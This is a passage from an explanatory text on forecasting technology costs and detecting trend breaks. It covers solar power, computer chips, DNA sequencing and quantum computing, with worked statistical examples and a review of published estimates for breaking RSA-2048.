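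Nordhaus's objection to learning models applies here, and the wartime data do not settle it for modern technologies. Even if much of the fall in costs came from the passage of time rather than from growing production, a fast transition could still be cheaper than burning fossil fuels, because solar power would get cheaper either way. But there would be less reason to build quickly instead of waiting for prices to fall.

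The choice of learning model adds uncertainty for young technologies. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, finds that the same learning rate can produce materially different cost projections under different assumptions. For example, a model may assume that experience in one country lowers costs everywhere or only in that country. A prediction interval from a single model does not include this uncertainty.

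#### Modules and whole power plants

A buyer of solar electricity pays for much more than modules. In the countries that Dardour and colleagues examined, modules and the inverters that convert their direct current into the grid's alternating current made up only about 35% of the cost of a large solar plant in 2025. Farmer and Lafond had declined to forecast the full cost of solar electricity because they lacked consistent data on the other components.

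Historically, the other costs of building a solar plant have fallen too. The average large solar plant cost $5,399 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 and $667 in 2025, in constant dollars. The cost fell by about 13% a year, slightly faster than the 10% that Farmer and Lafond projected for modules alone. Changes in cost vary widely between countries, however. In Germany the cost of a new plant rose by 40% between 2024 and 2025, although modules got cheaper, and in the United States it rose by 9%, partly because of import tariffs.

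The cost of electricity from solar panels has recently stopped falling. Dardour and colleagues' world averages, in 2025 dollars per megawatt-hour, fell from $408 in 2010 to $43 in 2023, which gives a drift of −0.17 and a volatility of 0.07. Farmer and Lafond's method, applied to those 13 yearly changes, gives a median forecast of $30 for 2025, with a 95% interval from about $23 to $40. The actual cost in 2025 was $44, above the interval.

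This test is somewhat biased against the model, because only someone who already knew about the pause would pick 2023 as the starting year. Higher financing costs in China, which builds most of the world's large solar plants, explain much of the pause. Installation costs were still falling in 2025. Dardour and colleagues expect costs to keep declining to 2035, but more slowly than before. Two flat years are not enough to distinguish a temporary rise in interest costs from a lasting change in the drift.

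#### Materials, storage and policy

The cost of materials such as silver could slow the decline in module costs. According to industry figures from Human Progress, the modules shipped in 2025 used about 7,244 tonnes of silver, or 21% of the world's supply. If modules still used the same amount of silver per watt, doubling yearly shipments would take more than 40% of that supply. In early 2026, solar cells already cost about a third more than the 2025 average, an increase that Dardour and colleagues attribute to higher silver prices.

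Manufacturers also learn to use less material. *A key feedback loop* cites research that attributes falling solar costs partly to this, and assumes in some of its scenarios that material use per unit of capacity falls by 20% with each doubling. That would ease the problem but not remove it, because twice the capacity would still need 60% more material. A forecast based on past prices reflects past savings of this kind, but not a shortage that becomes serious only when an industry grows very large.

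Solar power also needs backup or storage, which module prices don't include. Dardour and colleagues estimate that a large battery with four hours of storage cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour of capacity in 2025, around 95% less than in 2010. At good sites, solar plants with batteries could supply steady power with 95% reliability for less than $85 per megawatt-hour, nearly twice the average cost of solar alone. Power from new gas plants costs $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour where gas is cheap, and close to $100 in countries such as Italy and Japan.

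The cost of gas power, the point of comparison, also changes. A shortage of turbines, partly due to demand from data centres, roughly doubled the cost of building an efficient gas plant in the United States, to about $2,400 per kilowatt. A forecaster in 2026 has to decide whether to predict that the cost will stay at that level, as a random walk does, or that it will fall back as manufacturers make more turbines.

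Policy can move costs in either direction. Meng and colleagues partly credit widespread policies for the unexpectedly fast progress before 2019. Since 2023, investment in clean technology factories has fallen by about half, as China tried to curb overcapacity and the United States withdrew subsidies. Dardour and colleagues also find that financing costs vary about 2.3 times as much with a country's economic conditions as with the technology. Countries that buy identical panels at the same price can therefore pay quite different amounts for the electricity.

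## Computer chips and DNA sequencing: trends that changed slope

Computer chips and DNA sequencing show changes in trend more clearly than solar electricity does, because their records continue for years after the change and engineers know what caused it. Even so, different measures of the same chips give different dates for when progress slowed.

### Transistors and clock speed

In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. Ten years later he revised this to every two years, which lowered the slope of the predicted trend.

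Chip makers count a new generation each time the smallest feature on a chip gets 30% narrower, which roughly halves the area of a component. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel calculate in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017) that Intel took an average of 2.9 years per generation until 1994 and 1.9 years from then until 2014. Intel's chief executive later said the interval had lengthened to about two and a half years.

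Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor performs each second, rose along with the number of transistors for decades, then levelled off in the mid-2000s. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, find a plateau or a marked slowdown in clock speed, power use and the speed of single tasks, while transistor counts kept growing. A forecaster who tracked only transistors would have seen no break in those years, even though clock speed had almost stopped rising.

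The cause was heat. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C·V²·f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Under *Dennard scaling*, engineers reduced a transistor's dimensions and its voltage together. If both fall to 0.7 of their old values, C falls to 0.7 and V² to 0.49. The clock can then run 1.43 times as fast, and each transistor uses 0.49 times as much power. Since it also takes up 0.49 times the area, the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. Every generation therefore brought twice as many transistors and a faster clock at no cost in heat.

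This ended around 2004, because at very low voltages transistors leak current even when switched off. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else continues as before, each new transistor uses as much power as the old one in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. Engineers stopped raising the clock speed and used the extra transistors to put several processors, called *cores*, on one chip.

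More cores help only with work that a program can divide between them. If half of a task has to run in sequence, extra cores can at most halve the total time. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, used scores from a standard set of tests to compare how fast a computer finishes a single task with how many tasks it completes in a given time. Progress on single-task speed slowed around 2005, but the number of tasks completed in a given time kept improving at about the same rate until around 2015.

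### Slower progress or a worse price index

Prices should show whether buyers got less for their money after 2005. Coyle and Hampton matched test scores to chip prices and estimated how fast the cost of computation fell in three periods. They published the rates in base-10 logarithms, and the table gives them as ordinary percentages.

| Yearly change in the cost of computation | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
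|---|---|---|---|
| Many tasks, whole-number arithmetic | −44% | −22% | −11% |
| Single task, whole-number arithmetic | −22% | −13% | −5% |
| Single task, decimal arithmetic | −30% | −17% | +15% |
| Average of four processor tests | −36% | −19% | −3% |
| Graphics chips (from 2006) | | −28% | −17% |

Their abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s, but their estimates show a statistically significant slowdown after 2005 on three of the four tests. The increase in the last period for single tasks with decimals may partly reflect demand from AI users and the pandemic chip shortages.

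Many buyers switched to graphics chips for work that suits many small processors, so the trend in computing costs depends on the share of computing done on these chips. Coyle and Hampton had no data on that share, so they tried several assumptions. If it started at 1% in 2006 and grew by 10% a year, the combined cost fell by about 4% a year after 2015. If it grew by 30% a year, the combined cost fell by 17% a year, and the second slowdown almost disappeared.

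The official American price index for processors fell by only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013, but Byrne and colleagues estimate that prices adjusted for performance fell by 42% a year. The index appears to have followed the price of each chip model over time, which worked while Intel cut the prices of older models. Every model Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, compared with only about 20% of those introduced after 2009.

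Suppose a chip costs $300 in two successive years, and in the second year a new chip with 40% more performance goes on sale for the same price. An index that compares each chip only with itself shows no change, even though the price per unit of performance has fallen by 29%. The index would then show a break in the trend because Intel had changed how it posted prices.

Adjusting for quality does not always solve this. Byrne and colleagues also adjusted prices for technical features such as clock speed, and the price decline again appeared to slow sharply after 2004. Clock speed had stopped rising, so it no longer reflected the improvement users saw. Performance gains also slowed, from 60% a year in the 1990s to 29% a year between 2004 and 2013, but much less than gains in clock speed did.

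The two price studies also give different rates of decline. Byrne and colleagues' fall of 42% a year is a drift of −0.54, while Coyle and Hampton's average for 2005–2015 is a drift of −0.21. This gap is larger than the slowdown that Coyle and Hampton find after 2005. The rates need not match, because Byrne and colleagues studied Intel's desktop chips, while Coyle and Hampton's sample leans toward expensive servers. But a forecaster who switched from one series to the other partway through would create a large false break in the trend.

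### The fall in DNA sequencing costs

DNA sequencing means reading the order of DNA's chemical units, or bases. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of sequencing at the centres it funds. Until October 2007 the figures are for *Sanger sequencing*, which reads fragments of 500 to 600 bases. From January 2008 they are for "second-generation" machines, which read enormous numbers of shorter fragments at once. This is a clear regime change, because the new machines replaced the old method.

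Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, give the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome for each reporting period. Three stretches of the record have very different drifts:

| Period | Cost per genome, start and end | Drift | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | −0.43 | 35% |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | −1.71 | 82% |
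| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 to $562 | −0.25 | 22% |

A cost that halves every two years, as in Moore's law, has a drift of −0.35. Sequencing costs therefore fell slightly faster than Moore's law before 2008, about five times as fast for the next four years, and more slowly afterwards.

The cost fell unevenly in the last stretch. Grant reports in *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows* that it rose between April and October 2012. A new high-capacity machine then brought it down to roughly $1,000 in the middle of the decade, and it stayed near that level for several years. As of July 2026, Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) ended in 2022, so it doesn't cover the pace since then. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, but inflation was far too low to explain the differences between the three drifts.

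Changes in how costs are calculated also affect the series. NHGRI estimates the cost per genome by multiplying the cost of raw data by the size of the genome and the number of times the machine has to read each part. It assumed six readings for Sanger sequencing but 30 for the most common new machines, whose short fragments are harder to put together. In the year to October 2008, the cost of a million bases fell by a factor of 104, but the cost of a genome fell by a factor of 21.

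Wetterstrand and LoTempio also say that early reports included the cost of developing technology and software, and that NHGRI narrowed the definition to production costs during a funding period that began in 2004, but they give no exact date. The cost per genome fell by 54% in the year to October 2004, the largest fall before the new machines arrived. If the new definition was already in use, it may explain part of that fall.

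No method based on past costs would have predicted how far the cost of DNA sequencing fell after 2007. Farmer and Lafond's method, applied to the six roughly yearly changes before October 2007, gives a median forecast of $1.3 million for October 2011, with a 95% interval from about $280,000 to $5.8 million. The actual cost was 36 times lower than the bottom of that interval. DNA sequencing is one of their 53 technologies, so their pooled errors probably include misses of this kind.

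### Testing for a break at a known date

The standard test for a break at a known date is the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow. It fits one model to the whole record and separate models to the years before and after the date. If the separate models fit better by more than chance would explain, the test rejects the hypothesis that nothing changed.

For a random walk with drift, this amounts to comparing two averages. With m yearly changes before the date and n after it, the difference between the two estimated drifts has a standard error of

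K·√(1/m + 1/n)

where K is the volatility. A difference of about two standard errors is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose that a technology with a volatility of 0.15, like solar modules, has 20 years of data with a drift of −0.10, and the drift then changes to −0.20. The difference of 0.10 equals two standard errors when

0.15·√(1/20 + 1/n) = 0.05

which gives n = 16.4. The forecaster needs about 17 more years of data, by which time the cost will typically be less than a fifth of what the old trend predicted. For transistors, with a volatility of 0.24, a change in drift from −0.50 to −0.25 reaches two standard errors after about five years. Transistors are more volatile, but the change is two and a half times as large.

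Even these waiting times are optimistic, because when the true difference is exactly two standard errors, random shocks push the estimate above the threshold only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, the forecaster would need about 12 further years of data for transistors and nearly 200 for solar modules. The solar figure is so large because the 20 earlier years limit the precision of the comparison, however long the later record becomes.

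The calculation also assumes that shocks are independent. If a quarter of each shock carries over into the next year, the wait for solar modules rises from 17 years to about 40. If the fraction is 0.63, the value Farmer and Lafond used, the wait rises to about 120 years. Failing to find a break in a short record of technology costs is therefore very weak evidence that the drift has stayed the same.

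A change as large as the one in sequencing is visible much sooner. The logarithm of the cost per genome fell by 3.0 in the year to October 2008. Before that, it had fallen by an average of 0.43 a year, with a volatility of 0.18. But one year of data could not show whether the drift had changed or the new machines had caused a one-time drop, after which costs would go back to falling by 35% a year. Costs fell by an average of 72% a year over the next three years.

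### Searching for the date

The Chow test is valid only if the date of the suspected break comes from outside the data. The switch to new sequencing machines meets this condition because NHGRI recorded when it happened. Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 because Dennard scaling had ended shortly before, but they chose 2015 mainly to space the dates evenly. Their results show that costs fell more slowly in the later years, but not that the change came in 2015 rather than 2012, for example.

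Forecasters often pick the year in which the line on a chart seems to bend, then test whether the trend changed that year. This makes false alarms much more common, because random shocks will make some stretches of any record look faster than others, and the forecaster has chosen the date where the difference is largest. In effect, the forecaster has tested every date and reported only the best result.

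The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a procedure that accounts for this search. It calculates the Chow statistic at every permitted date and compares the largest value with a higher threshold. If that value exceeds the threshold, the procedure splits the record at that date and searches each part for another break.

For a single change in drift, with the common rule that at least 15% of the data must lie on each side of the break, the 5% threshold rises from about two standard errors to about 2.9. Detecting the change then takes about 13 years instead of five in the transistor example. In the solar example it takes centuries, because with 20 years of data before the change, the difference can never exceed three standard errors. The 15% rule also prevents the search from finding a break in the last three years of a 20-year record, and recent breaks are the ones a forecaster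 most needs to know about.

The rate at which processor prices fell changed enough for the test to detect it. In quarterly American data from 1987 to 2004, the test finds breaks in 1994 and 2001, both significant at the 5% level. Prices fell by 30% a year before the first break, 63% a year between the two and about 40% a year afterwards. In a yearly index of all chip prices from 1975 to 2004, the rate of decline roughly doubled after 1994, but the test finds only one break, in 1995, and it is significant only at the 10% level.

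A break in the price trend does not prove that the pace of engineering progress changed. The 1994 break coincides with Intel's move to shorter generations, but Byrne and colleagues' figures show no return to longer ones after the second break, in 2001. A recovery in Intel's profit margins explains much of the slower fall in prices. A forecaster who took the second break as evidence of approaching physical limits would have been wrong about the cause, and probably about how long the slowdown would last.

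### Faster than exponential

Computing may not have followed a single exponential trend over a century or more. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected data on over 200 devices, from hand calculation and mechanical adding machines to modern computers. The inflation-adjusted cost of a standard computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, and nearly all of the fall came after the Second World War.

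Nordhaus searched for the break date and found that 1944 fitted best, although it could not be distinguished statistically from neighbouring years. The drift was −0.006 before 1945, indistinguishable from zero, and −0.45 in the next decade. The change is almost seven standard errors, far above the significance threshold, even though that threshold is higher when the date is found by searching.

Nordhaus's measure of performance also changed around 1944, from the time needed for an addition to more general measures. This could have produced a false break, but he found that computing power and addition speed grew at nearly the same rate between 1900 and 1978, so the new measure is unlikely to be the main cause. Electronic computers also replaced mechanical ones around the time of the break.

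The drift later weakened to −0.22 between 1975 and 1985, then strengthened to −0.74 in the following decade. The second change is more than six standard errors. The earlier slowdown is just under two, and Nordhaus could not explain it.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, suggested that progress may have accelerated smoothly instead. They studied six long series on data storage, data transmission and calculation, and kept only the points that set a new record. In all six, a curve whose doubling time gets steadily shorter fitted significantly better than a constant exponential trend.

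In that curve, the doubling time falls by the same amount each year. If performance now doubles every ten years and the doubling time shrinks by a tenth of a year each year, the doubling time will reach zero in a century. Performance would then be infinite, which is impossible, so it must depart from the curve before that date. Nagy and colleagues estimated such dates for their series but found them too uncertain to be meaningful.

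Nagy and colleagues also fitted two exponential trends joined at a break, using a computer to choose its date. This model scored slightly better in five of the six series, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, but the differences were too small to settle which model was better. They still expected it to forecast poorly, because nothing in the model explains why a trend that has broken once should not break again.

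The choice between the two-trend model and the smooth curve matters much more for forecasts than for describing the past. After a break, the two-trend model predicts a constant rate of progress, while the smooth curve predicts ever faster progress. Coyle and Hampton's later data on general-purpose processors fit neither, because the decline in cost slowed twice after 2000. Farmer and Lafond take the older evidence to mean that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of up to about 50 years.

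### Long windows and short ones

Since small breaks take so long to detect, a forecaster usually has to decide how much old data to use without knowing whether the drift has changed. If a window contains n changes from after a break and p from before it, and the break changed the drift by δ, the expected squared error in the estimated drift is

[δ·p/(n + p)]² + K²/(n + p)

The first term comes from using outdated years and the second from random shocks. The table gives the square root of this sum for the two earlier examples, each with 20 years of data before the break.

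| Years since the break | Solar, last 5 years | Solar, all years | Transistors, last 5 years | Transistors, all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

For solar modules, a short window is never much better than a long one, even though the drift has doubled, and it has twice the error if there was no break. For transistors, the short window is clearly better within a few years. The right window therefore depends on the size of the break relative to the volatility, which forecasters seldom know in advance.

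Statisticians have several ways to avoid choosing a single window. One is to *discount* old data, for example by giving each year's change nine-tenths of the weight of the next year's. In a long record, the resulting estimate of drift is about as noisy as a plain average over 19 years. But five years after a break, the years since the break have 41% of the weight, compared with 26% in the plain average.

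Another is to let the drift itself follow a random walk:

μ(t) = μ(t−1) + w(t)

Here w(t) is a small random change in the drift. If w(t) has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the volatility is 0.15, the best estimate of the drift from a long record gives the latest year about 12% of the weight, so it is close to the estimate from discounting. But the prediction interval also allows for future changes in the drift, which add about two-thirds as much variance as ordinary shocks to a ten-year forecast and more than twice as much to a 20-year one. It is hard to estimate how much the drift varies. With 20 yearly changes, the estimate is often zero even when the true drift does move.

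A third method averages forecasts from several windows. Five years after the break in the solar example, windows of 5, 10, 15 and 20 years would give average drifts of −0.20, −0.15, −0.13 and −0.125. Their mean is −0.15, halfway between the old drift and the new one. The averaged forecast is rarely more accurate than the best of the four, but it avoids relying entirely on the worst.

There is very little evidence that these methods improve forecasts of technology costs. Of the 25 studies that Tsai and colleagues reviewed, three used exponential smoothing, which discounts old data, but all three forecast numbers of patents or papers rather than costs. Tsai and colleagues conclude that no method is generally accepted as superior. The most relevant test is still Farmer and Lafond's, in which longer windows gave smaller errors on average. That is evidence against very short windows, but it does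 not show whether discounting old data would do better than weighting all data equally.

Sequencing costs are an example of how giving more weight to recent data can backfire. A forecaster in October 2011 could have extended any of three past drifts to May 2022:

| Data used to estimate the drift | Drift | Forecast cost per genome, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 to October 2011 | −1.71 | $0.0001 |
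| September 2001 to October 2011 | −0.93 | $0.39 |
| September 2001 to October 2007 | −0.43 | $86 |
| Actual cost | | $562 |

The oldest data gave the least inaccurate forecast. Discounting each year by a tenth would have given a drift of −1.06, which is worse than weighting all years equally. This example deliberately starts in October 2011, an especially bad date because the rapid fall was about to end. A forecaster at the time had no statistical way to know that.

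Data other than past costs could have helped forecasters anticipate the first break. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, the sequencing centres began to report which machines they had in 2005, and NHGRI often collected figures on new machines before they entered production. Its staff therefore had reason to expect a change in 2008 that no analysis of past costs could have revealed.

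## Quantum computers: a forecast from scattered reports

Sequencing centres regularly reported their costs to one institute, but nobody kept such a record for quantum computers, so a forecaster has to assemble one from papers and company announcements. Sevilla and Riedel did this in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2020) for machines reported between 2003 and 2020. They put the chance of proof-of-concept fault-tolerant computation on superconducting chips before 2026, a date that has now passed, at under 5%. They also put the chance of a machine that could break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard, before 2039 at under 5%.

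A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, the quantum counterpart of ordinary bits. Qubits are fragile, and in 2020 the best machines could perform only about 1,000 operations before an error was likely. Error correction spreads the information of one *logical qubit* over many physical qubits, so the machine can detect and compensate for errors. This helps only if the physical error rate is below a threshold, which is about 1% for the *surface code*, the leading scheme for superconducting chips. Above the threshold, extra qubits add more errors than they remove. A computer is *fault-tolerant* if this protection continues while it computes.

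### One index from two measures

Sevilla and Riedel used the two numbers that laboratories most often published: the number of physical qubits, Q, and the error rate of an operation on two qubits, p. They combined them into an estimate of how many logical qubits a machine could support:

index = Q / [4·log(√10·p/10⁻¹⁸)/log(0.01/p) + 1]²

The squared term is the number of physical qubits needed for one logical qubit. The 10⁻¹⁸ is the target error rate for a logical qubit, one error in a billion billion operations. The index can take fractional values, unlike a real count of logical qubits, so it also describes machines far too small to have even one.

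They set the milestone for fault tolerance at an index of 1. They set the one for RSA-2048 at 4,100, because a published method for factoring a 2,048-bit number needed about that many logical qubits.

| Error rate, p | Physical qubits for an index of 1 | Physical qubits for an index of 4,100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 46,800 | 192 million |
| 0.1% | 3,970 | 16 million |
| 0.01% | 900 | 3.7 million |

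Cutting the error rate from 0.5% to 0.1% raises the index as much as having twelve times as many qubits. Close to the 1% threshold, the index is so sensitive to the error rate that it is hardly usable. A machine with an error rate of 0.8% scores 4.5 times as high as a machine of the same size with a rate of 0.9%, and the index is undefined at 1% or more. Only 12 of the 52 machines in the data had an index value.

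### A line through the records

Because the index had so few values, Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated the two measures separately and calculated the index from the results. They took 39 reports on superconducting machines from 2007 to 2020 and, for each measure, kept only those that set a new record. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of each set of records and extended it. To get an interval, they repeated the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the reports, a method called the bootstrap.

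The index reached 1 between early 2026 and early 2033 with 90% confidence, with a median of early 2030. It reached 4,100 between mid-2039 and mid-2058, with a median of early 2050. The two "under 5%" statements are the early ends of these intervals. (The paper's conclusion gives 2024 instead of 2026 for the first, which does not match the model's results.)

Each line is a trend-stationary model, and the interval reflects only uncertainty about where the lines run. Sevilla and Riedel would have preferred Farmer and Lafond's random walk, but they had too few index values for it, and nobody had extended that method to two measures at once. If shocks to quantum hardware accumulate, Sevilla and Riedel's intervals are too narrow.

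The lines were also fitted to very few points. A typical resample contained 11 records for the number of qubits and six for the error rate. When Sevilla and Riedel used only data from 2014 onward, the forecast milestones came substantially earlier, and when they fitted all reports instead of only records, the milestones came far later. Progress may have sped up around 2014, but there were too few points to distinguish a real change from noise.

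They tested the method by hindcasting. They fitted it to data that ended in 2015, 2016, 2017 or 2018, forecast the best index in each later year up to 2019, and reported that the actual value fell outside the 90% interval for one of the ten forecasts. That is the expected number of misses, but the test was easy to pass because the intervals were so wide. The one-year forecast for 2019 had an interval from 0.0013 to 0.080, a factor of 62, and the four-year forecast for 2019 had one that spanned a factor of about 400,000. The ten forecasts also covered only four years, and the record did not change between 2017 and 2018, so there were only three different outcomes to predict. No hindcast reached more than four years ahead, so the test doesn't show how well the method forecasts 19 years ahead.

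### What a list of records leaves out

When Sevilla and Riedel knew only the year of a report, they dated it 1 June. That date can be off by up to seven months, which hardly matters in a forecast whose interval spans seven years. The gaps between reports matter much more, because a list of records has no entry for a year in which nothing improved.

Suppose the largest quantum computer has 10 qubits in 2010, 20 in 2014 and 40 in 2018, and that no larger one appears by 2026. An exponential trend through these three records doubles every four years and gives 160 qubits for 2026, four times the true number. The eight years without progress do not affect the forecast because they added no records. A yearly series of the largest machine so far would include those flat years, and the estimated drift would fall to a doubling every eight years.

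Records also improve when more people try. If ten laboratories build machines of varying quality, the best will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and if a hundred do, it will be about 2.5 above. Given the scatter in Sevilla and Riedel's qubit counts, going from ten laboratories to a hundred would make the largest machine 2.3 times as big, even if the typical machine had not changed. Part of a trend in records may therefore come from growth in the number of laboratories, and that part will slow when the field stops expanding.

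Sevilla and Riedel included company announcements as well as papers in their data. A series of records never gets worse, so if a company reports an error rate lower than the true one, the false record stays in the series and hides real improvements until somebody beats it.

Combining the record qubit count with the record error rate can also overstate progress, because the two records may belong to different machines. Suppose one laboratory has a machine with 1,000 qubits and an error rate of 0.5%, and another has one with 100 qubits and an error rate of 0.1%. Their indices are 0.021 and 0.025. Combining the two records gives an index of 0.25, which no existing machine has reached. At the growth rate implied by the median forecast, about 52% a year, that tenfold exaggeration would make the forecast date for a milestone five or six years too early.

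How serious this is depends on whether designers have to trade one measure against the other. Among the 40 machines of all types with data on both measures, those with more qubits tended to have higher error rates than others of the same date. Among the 31 superconducting machines, the relationship was weaker and could easily have been due to chance. Sevilla and Riedel ignored the possible trade-off in their forecast and regarded the result as a soft upper limit on the speed of progress.

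### Did fault tolerance arrive early?

The most important result before the deadline came from *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024), which describes a logical qubit built from 101 physical ones. Each increase of two in the *code distance*, a measure of how large an error the code can withstand, cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. Adding physical qubits therefore made the stored information safer, as theory had predicted. The largest version still had an error rate of 0.143% per correction cycle, about fifteen orders of magnitude above the 10⁻¹⁸ in the index.

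A quantum computer must compute with information as well as store it. The surface code can protect a limited set of operations, known as Clifford gates, fairly directly. A general-purpose computer also needs specially prepared *magic states*. *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor* (Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues, December 2025) reports a method that cut the error in such states by a factor of 40, although it discarded 92% of attempts.

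The next steps came after the deadline. In *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a full set of Clifford gates on a 107-qubit chip in July 2026. They described it as the first such demonstration with repeated error correction and no discarding of bad runs. Their gate between two logical qubits had a fidelity of 0.643, where 1 is perfect, which was still too low for a long computation. They left magic states and the complete universal computer for later work.

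Whether the forecast was right depends on what "proof-of-concept fault-tolerant computation" means:

| Reading | Achieved on superconducting chips before 2026? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| An index of 1 | No | Held |
| A logical qubit that improves as it grows | Yes, in August 2024 | Failed |
| A complete set of protected logical gates | No | Held |

The first reading is the strongest, because Sevilla and Riedel chose that definition themselves. It is also hard to meet. IBM's 2023 Condor chip had 1,121 qubits, but even with an error rate of 0.1% its index would have been only 0.28. The second reading has some support in their text, which at one point describes the milestone as proof-of-concept error correction. On that reading, something they considered very unlikely happened more than a year before their cutoff date. But their abstract refers to computation, and Google's logical qubit only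 stored information.

Other readings fall between the second and the third. Lin and colleagues note that other groups had already performed individual protected operations on superconducting chips. Specialists still disagree about much simpler terms. *Scalable Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, September 2026) tested ten studies against four conditions that Microsoft and the company Qolab had just proposed for calling a logical qubit "scalable".

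On the best reading, the forecast held, but this is weak evidence for the method, because a sceptic who expected no fault-tolerant quantum computer this century would also have been right so far. The rest of the interval will be more informative, since the model gives a 50% chance of such a computer by early 2030 and a 95% chance by early 2033. IBM (2026) plans to deliver Starling, which it expects to be the world's first fault-tolerant quantum computer, in 2029.

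Another type of hardware may already have reached this milestone. Quantinuum's Helios computer uses trapped ions (electrically charged atoms held in place) instead of superconducting circuits. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% on Helios. In December 2026, Quantinuum announced a universal fault-tolerant computation on the same machine, according to *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026). Sevilla and Riedel had chosen superconducting chips partly because more papers gave both numbers for them, but the technology with the most data isn't necessarily the first to reach a milestone.

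### The target for RSA-2048

No machine is anywhere near an index of 4,100, so nothing has contradicted the second forecast. But breaking RSA-2048 no longer requires such a machine. Researchers have found cheaper ways to run the calculation, and the estimated size of the computer has shrunk:

| Estimate published | Type of qubit | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ordinary superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
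| May 2025 | Ordinary superconducting | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| October 2026 | Cat | 23,000 | 3.1 days |
| November 2026 | Ordinary superconducting | 1 million | 2.7 days |
| November 2026 | Cat | 52,000 | 13.5 hours |

Craig Gidney of Google co-wrote the 2019 estimate and made the one in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025). Part of the reduction in qubits between the two comes from accepting a longer run. Both November figures are from *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026), which also gives an estimate of 3.2 million ordinary qubits for a 16-hour run. That run takes twice as long as the 2019 design's but uses less than a sixth of the qubits, so most of the reduction does not come from running longer.

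By a rough calculation, this could move the forecast several years earlier. At an error rate of 0.1%, an index of 4,100 corresponds to 16 million physical qubits. If 1 million are enough, the required index falls to about 250. On the fastest of Sevilla and Riedel's three published trajectories, the index grows by about 85% a year and would reach the required level around the start of 2035 instead of mid-2039. On the median trajectory, it would do so in about 2043 instead of 2050.

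*Cat qubits* are superconducting circuits that make one of the two basic types of error extremely rare, so the machine needs far less error correction. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives the estimate of 23,000 and assumes that this type of error never occurs. Sevilla and Riedel's model should not be applied to this estimate, because they fitted their trend to machines that used other kinds of qubit, and we cannot infer from progress on those how soon anyone can build 23,000 good cat qubits. Applying it anyway, by lowering the target to 23,000, would move the 5% date to about the end of 2028.

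The second forecast therefore still stands as a forecast about hardware, but its 5% chance before 2039 no longer applies to RSA-2048, and the true chance is probably higher. Sevilla and Riedel assumed that error rates would keep falling exponentially, though they doubted it themselves, and slower progress would lower the chance. Engineers may find it increasingly hard to perfect a single operation, and may get more from adding qubits. Even so, a sixteenfold reduction in the target is a large change to weigh against that doubt.

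A forecaster could also extrapolate the estimated size of the required machine as a second time series. From 2019 to 2025, the estimated number of ordinary qubits needed fell by about 39% a year. But this series has the same defects as the hardware data. It has few points and irregular dates, and researchers have little reason to publish an estimate higher than the last one. Their methods for finding improvements are also changing. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes using a large language model to search for more efficient circuits. The 2019 design needed 2.7 billion *Toffoli gates*, a resource-intensive type of logical operation, and the new circuits need fewer than 1 billion.

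### Steps and waits

A forecaster can model the jumps and flat stretches directly instead of drawing a smooth line through the records. Sood, James and colleagues did this in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012) for 25 technologies in lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best performance, such as light per watt, of any product on sale. If a later source confirmed that nothing had changed, they entered the intervening years as flat. Both this study and the quantum forecast are among the 25 studies that Tsai and colleagues reviewed.

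Their *step-and-wait model* has one part for the size of the next improvement and another for the time until it arrives. Both quantities vary randomly around an average, and each technology has its own averages. Leaving aside other influences, the forecast for the next step is

expected step = [n/(n + k)]·(the technology's own average step) + [k/(n + k)]·(the typical step across all technologies)

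Here n is the number of steps so far, and k depends on how much technologies differ from one another and how much steps vary within each technology. If k is 4, the forecast for a technology with four past steps gives equal weight to its own history and to that of other technologies. A technology with no past steps gets the typical value. The model forecasts the wait before the next step in the same way, and forecast performance stays flat until that step.

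The average step divided by the average wait gives a long-run rate of growth, comparable to a drift. For magnetic storage, the expected step is 0.35 in the logarithm of performance and the expected wait is 1.25 years, which gives a rate of 0.28 a year. For incandescent bulbs, the step is 0.11 and the wait is almost 20 years.

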